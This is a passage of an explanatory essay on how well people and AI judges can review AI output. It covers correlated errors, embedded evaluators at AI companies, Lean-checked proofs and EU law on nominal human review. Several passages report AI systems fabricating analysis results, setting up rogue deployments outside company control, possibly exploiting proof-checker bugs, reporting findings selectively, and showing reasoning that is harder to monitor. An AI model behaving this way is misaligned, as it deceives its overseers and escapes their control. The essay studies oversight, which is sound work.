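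The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't measure how often that happened, so it is not ρ. It is still a problem for review, because a model that would have made the same mistake has little reason to object to the draft.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable. This could cancel some of the benefit of better reviewers. Suppose, as an invented example, that two models each miss 10% of faults and ρ is 0.2. Both then miss the same 2.8% of faults. If their successors each miss only 5% but ρ rises to 0.6, both miss the same 3.1%, so the pair does slightly worse even though each model misses half as many faults. Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them,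 even after allowing for differences in accuracy.

Models also tend to prefer their own output, partly because a strong model's answer is often the better one. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues used questions with checkable answers to separate justified preference from bias. Stronger models were mostly right to prefer their own answers, but when they had answered wrongly, they showed more bias towards their own answer than weaker models did. Letting a model reason at length before it judged reduced this bias. For a foundation that has the same model write and review its drafts, bias towards wrong answers matters most, because those are the drafts a review needs to stop.

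Many drafts have no answer key, and when judging these, AI judges can agree with each other while experts disagree. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a study from the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, compared two ways of having a language model summarise and interpret a collection of documents. One used a single prompt. The other added steps borrowed from cognitive science, such as identifying hidden assumptions and noting what the documents left out. The 758 documents came from machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy.

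Judges based on Claude Opus 4.6 scored the method with extra steps between 15.6% and 32.0% higher than the single prompt. Judges from two other model families also favoured it, by somewhat smaller margins. But of four experts who didn't know which method had produced which text, two preferred the single prompt, one preferred the extra steps and one saw no meaningful difference. The AI judges had praised the longer method most for bringing out assumptions, which the experts who preferred the single prompt considered common knowledge in their field.

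Four experts are too few to settle which method is better. The study is stronger evidence that agreement among AI judges can reflect shared preferences. When the researchers removed the scoring criteria and asked only for a preference, models from two families chose the longer method 96.2% of the time. So the foundation could get models from three companies to approve a draft that contained nothing new to its hydrologist.

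Bertran and colleagues used an AI reviewer on a larger scale. Four language models carried out 4,946 complete data analyses, and one of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.5, audited every one. The auditor read the full record of each run, including the code and its output, so it had a fair amount of independent information. In early trials, some models had confidently reported results they had made up, which would have been hard to detect from the report alone.

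When the analysts had neutral instructions, the auditor rejected 5% of the analyses by its own model, Sonnet 4.5, and between 19% and 29% of those by the other three. Sonnet 4.5 may have done better work, or the auditor may have been more forgiving of its habits, and we can't tell which from the rejection rates alone. The auditor rejected 48% of Sonnet 4.5's analyses when the instructions encouraged the analyst to hunt for a supportive result, so it was not always lenient toward its own model. An auditor from another company would have helped to settle the question, although the evidence on correlated errors suggests it would not have settled it completely.

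### When repeated runs agree

Agreement among a language model's answers may only show that the model is consistent, even though people reasonably treat agreement between advisers as a sign that the advice is sound. In the simulations for Anthropic's trial, the unmodified agent chose the same combination of methods in 91% of 123 runs, so three departments that consulted it separately would all get that combination about 75% of the time (0.91³).

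Bertran and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite. Their AI analysts all received the same data, hypothesis and quantity to estimate, but often reached conflicting conclusions. In one task, about television news and political views, the estimated effects ranged from negative to positive even among analyses that passed the audit.

The two results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Bertran and colleagues used four models and five sets of instructions, and let their analysts decide how to clean the data, which variables to include and which statistical model to fit. The 91% comes from repeated runs of one agent on a task built around a few two-way choices. A foundation that always uses the same model with the same prompt is much closer to the second case.

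Changing the prompt produces more variety, but it gives whoever writes the prompt some control over the result. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical instructions and those that most strongly encouraged the analyst to look for confirmation. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a much smaller difference. The audit removed many bad analyses, but the instructions still shifted the conclusions of those that passed. Checking that each analysis is defensible doesn't determine which one the board will read, as with the five sound applications competing for one grant.

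A programme officer who wanted a grant approved could run the reviewing model twenty times with different instructions and forward the most favourable review. The model has no stake in the grant, but the officer does, so the review would lack independence of interests.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In late 2026, two of the largest AI developers began letting outside organisations work inside them as evaluators, an arrangement known as *embedded assessment*. The evaluators assess how the company trains its models, whether its safeguards work and whether the evidence supports its claims about risk. They do not approve each output, so in Manheim and Homewood's terms this is oversight and not control. A favourable assessment might give the foundation more reason to trust a model in general, but nobody at METR will check whether 9,000 people live in the flood zone.

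Their work is also periodic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated, examined whether AI agents inside those companies could set up *rogue deployments*, roughly copies of themselves running outside the company's control. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small ones but could not make them highly robust. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year, by which time the companies would have newer models.

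Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. In the same article, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face cautions that access alone is not enough, since repeating a test may require the model's weights, and testing only the model may miss the effect of the software around it.

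OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

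| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data and records, for four set questions | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what belongs in them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
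| Limits on findings | Anthropic has no veto | Information from employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or separate proof | No published results on models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also allows the company to ask for a delay before publication. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models works much like a veto, and it covers the models outsiders know least about. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also report which requests for access OpenAI declined, so readers can at least see where the company limited the evidence.

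Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but says it falls short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. He thinks Goodfire's role, mainly to give OpenAI's researchers findings they can use, looks a lot like contract work. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might well discourage the employee with the most to report. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

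Redaction has already had a large effect at Anthropic. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the assessment, METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a legitimate concern. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Even so, members of the public who read the assessment have to rely on METR because, much like the hydrologist with only the draft, they cannot check the evidence.

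A review's independence depends partly on who pays for it. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce is also taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Anthropic, however, will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding this work, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

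An evaluator that refuses payment can still have other ties to the company it reviews. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. He also points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. An evaluator whose access depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid conflict with that company.

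METR's published work gives some evidence against the harshest version of this criticism. In May, it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in July had been low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would be unlikely to publish that. However, both reviews accepted the company's overall conclusion about risk, so they don't show what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use. Anthropic could not veto that finding, but it would still decide whether to keep using the model.

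## What reviewers can verify, and how much of it

How easily an independent reviewer can still miss a fault depends on the kind of claim she is checking. The foundation's hydrologist can redo the model's multiplication in a minute without trusting the model. She can check how many people live in the flood zone against the census, which takes longer. But she cannot look up whether this valley should come before the other four sound applications. A draft usually mixes all three kinds of claim, so a review may catch most faults on one page and few on the next.

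### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The argument that review limits a model's power is strongest in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that every zero of this function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. The proof is 17 million lines long. Reading it at a line a minute for eight hours a day would take about 97 years, but mathematicians certified it as correct within a day.

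They could do this because the proof is in Lean, a programming language for stating and proving theorems. Whoever writes a Lean proof can use helper programs to fill in routine steps, but the finished proof spells out every step. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows, by one of a fixed set of rules, from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel, including code from language models, as "untrusted search". Even a careless or dishonest author cannot get a false theorem past the kernel unless the kernel itself has a bug.

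Kernels sometimes have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people found a short series of them in Lean and similar systems in 2026, once AI models had become good at looking for them. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, though Breitner has not yet seen one try this without being told to. The usual defence is to run several checkers written by different programmers, in the hope that they won't share the same bug. Knight and Leveson's experiment with students showed why this can't be assumed without evidence. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, depends less on that assumption because it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

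The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked Alpöge's files. Dozens of people compiled them and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem exactly matched the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Several checkers, including con-leche, then accepted the proof. They worked on an inert export, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered.

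*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check on servers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein ran this check with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model had found the proof. That would be a serious weakness in a review of the foundation's drafts, but it hardly matters here because he published his scripts and other people reached the same result without him.

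Mathematicians could verify that the theorem is true much sooner than most of them could explain why, and the evidence does not depend on their opinion of Claude. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, but it still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright and took some of its inputs from the Lean files.

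### What people still have to check

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a particular statement in Lean, but it does not check whether that statement is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at a glance. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The two-line version is false because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

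That mistake would come to light, since nobody can prove a false statement. Statements that are accidentally too easy to prove are more dangerous, because a reader who saw only that the proof had compiled would have no reason to suspect a problem. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every even prime above 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. Notes for a VIASM (2026) mini-course in Hanoi warn about theorems of this kind, which hold only under a condition that may never be met.

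This part of the review was easy for the Riemann hypothesis. The statement is short and uses definitions that experts in Lean and number theory had examined. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before the proof existed. Because people had fixed the question before the model answered it, the model had no chance to make it easier.

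Reviewers sometimes have little independent evidence that an AI's output is right. The AI company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. According to the Xena blog, the theorem's formal statement depends on an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 lines of definitions affect its meaning. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. By far the best evidence that those definitions were right was that the proof worked, which is reasonable evidence but comes from the output under review.

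Lean code released with a paper may not state the paper's main result, as OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematics shows. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and about 45% of them came with some Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code that Xena discusses, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One manuscript announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed that this theorem was the conjecture itself, but a reader in a hurry could easily have assumed it was.

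The following day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts that had no Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three to one sign error, which broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A tired reader can easily miss a wrong sign that a kernel would reject. According to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese market-news report, OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting statements. Experts can't have read all 722 manuscripts closely in one day, so the three withdrawals reflect only the errors found by then and don't establish a low error rate.

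Some software now allows the same kind of check. In *Lean* (2026), Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes an AI model that converted a widely used compression library into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) built a system that translates working cryptographic code into Lean and has AI provers show that it meets its specification. In both cases, a person must decide what "correct" means. The cryptographic proofs apply to the original code only if the translation into Lean is faithful.

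Where a check like this is available, it meets nearly all the requirements that the argument for confined models sets for a reviewer. It doesn't become less reliable with repetition or depend on the author's account of the work, and it can reject that work. The foundation can use something similar for budget totals, eligibility rules and deadlines, but nobody knows how to express "this is the best use of the money" as a statement that Lean can check.

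### Correct findings keep their influence

Even a perfect check removes only part of a model's influence. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic on July 28, 2026, describes an attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard, and experts had examined it for two years without breaking it. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Strength is counted in bits, so a key that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take 2⁶⁴, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer.

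PostQuantum.com, which covers this field, reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had given Claude any say over American standards, and the designers had good reason to look for a mistake in the attack. If Claude had found nothing, they would almost certainly have kept HAWK under consideration, as they had for two years. So Claude's decision power over the withdrawal was probably close to 1.

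This is desirable, because a false report of an attack would have failed as soon as a cryptographer tried to follow it, and a true one was a good reason to end HAWK's candidacy. Checking reduces D towards zero for wrong findings and leaves it unchanged for right ones. The claim that review gives a model "little power" is therefore right about the model's errors, but a model that is usually right will have a great deal of influence even under the best possible review.

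Selective reporting also remains a problem. If a model examined every candidate for a standard, found flaws in all of them and reported only some of the flaws, each report would pass the strictest check, but the wrong candidate could still be chosen. There is no sign that this happened with HAWK.

### Results that a test can measure

Many useful outputs can't be proved correct but can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy. Public tests already measure these faults. An agent proposed a method, trained a model with it for about half an hour, and looked at the scores before trying again. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

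A reviewer can check this work by rerunning the test, even if she does not find the agent's reasoning convincing. But an agent that tries many methods against the same test may find one that does well on that test and little else. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried the best methods on a test that the agents had not optimised for, on longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over. Like the census in the hydrologist's case, a fresh test provides information that was not selected by whoever did the work.

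*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), a forum post by the user frmsaul, calls such problems "number-go-up tasks" and argues that people could delegate them even to AIs they do not trust, but would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. That decision can matter more than anything the agent does afterwards. The analysts in Anthropic's trial mostly let the agent decide how to measure productivity, and even a flawless calculation would not have shown whether the measure was a good one.

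### Long reports and planted faults

A typical draft for the foundation's board is harder to check than a test score because it makes dozens of claims and cites sources for some of them. Checking each claim requires opening the source and reading it. Developers increasingly give this work to AI judges. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how well the judges do it.

The test used records of AI agents that search for information and write long reports. An AI editor planted one fault in a copy of each record, such as a missing piece of evidence or a badly chosen search, and changed nothing else. Two people with graduate-level training confirmed that the copy had the fault and the original did not. An AI judge scored the two versions separately, succeeding if it gave the original the higher score. The 472 pairs covered faults in the agents' reasoning, tool use and final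 reports.

The best judge for each type succeeded on 45.7% of the reasoning faults, 54.5% of the tool-use faults and 47.5% of the faults in reports. A tie counted as a failure, so a judge that gave every report the same mark would have scored zero, and one of the weaker models did score zero on reasoning. These figures are therefore better than a coin toss, though they look similar. Still, about half the time, the best available judge did not mark a report down for a fault that a trained person could confirm. Faults in the handling of evidence were among the hardest to detect.

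The judges did better when they assessed one step or passage at a time. GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning faults rose from 37% to 56%, and that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 24% to 55%. Presumably a single bad step barely changes the overall impression of a long and mostly competent record. Some faults, such as a report drifting away from its question, were easier to detect when the judges assessed the whole. The foundation would benefit from having its reviewer check a draft claim by claim and then reread it from the beginning, although doing both takes longer.

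All the judges in this study are older than the best models of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. Planted faults may also differ from natural ones, because an agent that misunderstood the question would probably make several related mistakes, which might be easier to notice than one altered sentence.

Reviewers of AI agents often read the model's written reasoning as well as its output, hoping to see how it reached a conclusion. But the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that this reasoning reveals less than it used to.

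### Choosing between proposals

For a judgment call, a reviewer has no source to open and no test to rerun. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied the task of deciding which of two research proposals is better, which closely resembles the foundation's work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, all on AI safety. Ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart.

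The best-scoring AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's favourite 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Nearly all the other models scored within the range expected from chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would have agreed with the researcher's choice 77% of the time. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models and reported in a November 2026 post, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, that two scored near chance and OpenAI's scored lower still.

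The models did poorly partly because they dwelt on how well each proposal answered its prompt, which their instructions, like the researchers', told them not to do. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, which implies that it agreed with them on only about four of the other 18. Removing the prompt improved the models' results on those 18 by 17 points. Some models' choices also depended on which proposal came first. These look like faults that developers can reduce, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

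Human agreement reached 77% only after Baig and colleagues set aside the pairs of proposals on which people were unsure or saw little difference. Before any discussion or filtering, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time, little better than chance. The filtering was sensible for a test that needs right answers, but a foundation cannot set aside its difficult applications. On those, one expert reviewer may agree with another only slightly more often than chance.

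More time might have helped. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, which matches the paper's figure of 150 minutes, including discussion, for each batch of 15. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so "accuracy" here means agreement with a person, and a model with better judgment than the researchers would have lost marks when it disagreed with them.

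AI models look much stronger when an experiment can settle who was right. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models and 24 human experts fixed problems in AI research and measured how much computing each needed to reach a given result. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as the best expert on each task, though the uncertainty is wide. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, similarly found that the newest models designed better political science studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

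Reviewers are therefore weakest at the point where a project's direction is set. If two experts agree 53% of the time, nobody could show that a reviewer who rejects the model's choice has corrected an error. She has replaced the model's preference with her own. That reduces the model's decision power, and an organisation may have good reasons to want its own people's preferences to count. But it works only if the reviewer forms her own preference before she adopts the one in the draft, and no later test would reveal whether she did.

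### When there is more output than time

Reviewers also need enough hours. Suppose the foundation becomes a clearing house for others and its model writes 400 drafts a day. Four reviewers with six hours each have 1,440 minutes between them, or 3.6 minutes per draft. If a real check takes 30 minutes, the share they can check is

(4 × 360) / (400 × 30) = 0.12

or 48 drafts out of 400. Suppose they catch 90% of the faults in the drafts they check, and the rest go to the board unread. They then stop about 11% of all faults, although each of them is an excellent reviewer.

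A check of 12% is still useful for finding faults that recur across drafts, but it will miss most isolated mistakes. If 20 of the 400 drafts share a fault, a random sample of 48 will include at least one of them about 93% of the time, and the foundation can then recheck the other drafts. If only one draft is badly wrong, the sample will miss it 88% of the time. The foundation could improve on random sampling by checking the most expensive grants first. It would be unwise to use the model's own confidence to choose which drafts get a full check, because reviewers would then not read the drafts with high-confidence mistakes. Using a second AI model to check the other 352 would help to the extent that the two models' errors are not correlated.

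Mechanical checks reduce this problem but don't remove it. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own computer ran out of memory, and the author declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. With the right machine, though, one person can check millions of lines. Manuscripts without Lean code can't be checked this way. If each took a specialist a week, the roughly 400 that OpenAI released in October would take one person more than seven years. 金融界 quotes a statement in which a group of professional mathematicians called the mass release a display of power and objected that mathematicians had not asked for the work.

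When a model produces more than reviewers can check, an organisation can let the queue grow or shorten each check. For software maintainers, the queue has mostly grown. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the security flaws its models have found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports a critical review of that ledger by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been sent to maintainers. About 4% of the total therefore had a recorded fix. Some of the others may be recent, or their maintainers may have fixed them without anyone updating the ledger.

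A security flaw is fairly easy to verify, since a working demonstration usually settles whether it exists. Repairing it takes longer, because someone has to understand the code, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. The resulting backlog limits the model's influence, consistent with the argument for confinement, because a report changes no software until a maintainer acts on it. But the backlog delays good reports as much as bad ones, and attackers can exploit the flaws in the meantime. It also gives influence to whoever sorts the queue. If maintainers can handle only one report in twenty, the order in which reports arrive may determine which flaws they repair.

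Health insurance provides an older example of the shortened check, with software far simpler than a language model. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system at the American insurer Cigna that compared the diagnosis on a claim with the test or treatment the doctor had billed for. If the two did not match on Cigna's list, the system flagged the claim for denial, and a company doctor signed off on the denial. According to company records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor described approving denials in batches of 50 without opening the files.

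Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for common, relatively inexpensive procedures and paid most of the claims it handled automatically. It also said the review came after treatment, so no patient was refused care because of it. These points bear on how much harm the system did, but a doctor still could have contributed little in 1.2 seconds, which is too short to read a patient's name and diagnosis, let alone disagree with the result. If the software had flagged a different 300,000 claims, the doctors would presumably have denied those. Whether the law accepts such a signature as a doctor's decision is a separate question.

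Cigna can fairly argue that a doctor doesn't need to reread every result of a simple matching rule. But then the doctors' 100 hours would have been better spent checking a random sample. At ten minutes per claim, they could have examined 600 claims and estimated the share of wrong denials to within about four percentage points, while still leaving most claims unread.

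## How the law tells a human decision from a nominal one

What Cigna's doctors did looks like *nominal review*, which formally takes place but almost never changes the outcome. Under European Union law, a decision that receives only nominal review may count as fully automated. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

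Organisations can still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

Article 22 protects individuals, so a town that applied for a flood-warning system could not rely on it. But if the foundation also awarded scholarships and its model recommended which students to reject, a rejected student might well be able to use Article 22. The foundation would then have to show that a person had really decided.

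Paying somebody to click "approve" would not stop the foundation's decisions from being "solely" automated. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies the software's output without any actual influence on the result. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In July 2025 the Dutch regulator published more detailed guidance, which requires reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

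Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but loosened its rules on automated decisions in February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Those safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, so someone still has to work out who decided. The amended British provisions for law enforcement, headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), define solely automated decisions as those with "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, cites evidence in its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) that organisations are implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

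### A credit score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates how likely consumers are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held and for the deletion of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its partners made the actual decisions about contracts.

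This argument is very close to the one about confined models. SCHUFA could not refuse anyone a loan. It supplied a score, and a lender with full formal authority decided how to use it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) did not accept that this put SCHUFA outside Article 22. Its judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) sets out three conditions for the article to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating a score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The referring German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", which met the third condition. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the score plays a determining role in whether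 someone gets credit.

The judges were also concerned that the law would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its scoring, and the bank could not explain it either, because banks generally don't have that information. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another formally issue the decision.

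The judgment did not ban credit scoring. The case went back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provides an exception, as the law firm Michalsons notes. Under the CJEU's test, a score counts as a decision only if the lender "draws strongly" on it, but the court gave no figure for how strongly. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome depended on a factual finding about what banks do with a low score.

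Drawing strongly on a score is close to the idea of decision power (D), but refusal rates measure D imperfectly because people with low scores tend to have worse finances. A careful bank that investigated every applicant from scratch might refuse nearly as many low-scoring applicants as a bank that simply followed the score. The careful bank would have a good defence under the CJEU's test, but would need records of its investigations to prove it.

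In February 2025 the CJEU went further on what people can find out about automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

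The SCHUFA judgment applies less clearly to a model used inside one organisation. The CJEU was concerned about a gap in legal protection because three parties were involved and the bank lacked information that SCHUFA held. A foundation that runs its own model can't blame another company for its own failure to provide information. A dispute about its scholarships would more likely be about whether its reviewer had contributed anything to the decision.

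### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether humans had really decided to deactivate four Uber drivers' accounts. Uber had deactivated them for alleged fraud without speaking to the drivers. The drivers wanted an explanation, and their right to one depended partly on whether the decisions were solely automated. Uber replied that its software only raised a signal, and that a Risk team in Kraków then investigated each case by hand.

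A lower court accepted this account in 2021, but the appeal court did not. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* describes the ruling as a rejection of Uber's "human in the loop" defence.

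The court expected Uber to show that the team's review of the fraud signals was real, and Uber failed to do so. The court did not establish that the team had rubber-stamped the signals. Placing the burden on Uber seems fair, because Uber controls the records and a driver has no way to find out what happened in Kraków. But under this approach, an organisation with a conscientious reviewer could still lose if it had no records.

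According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court found that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers, but there was not enough evidence for the fourth. The case was about information, so no driver got an account back through it. The information was also slow to arrive. WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023) reports that a district court found Uber had not complied for two drivers and owed €584,000 in penalties, at €4,000 a day. In related rulings on the same day in April, which also covered the rival platform Ola, the appeal court treated several other processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers.

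In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automatic deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The fine gives little guidance on how much review is enough, because it rests on what *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, calls a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes part of this, saying it never automated permanent deactivations, according to *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions*, a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Uber has appealed, and by October no court had given a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

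### What the AI Act requires of overseers

Article 22 applies to decisions, whereas the EU's AI Act regulates the systems that help to make them. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, and requires that people can effectively oversee such systems while they are in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies a high-risk system must enable the people overseeing it to:

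- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

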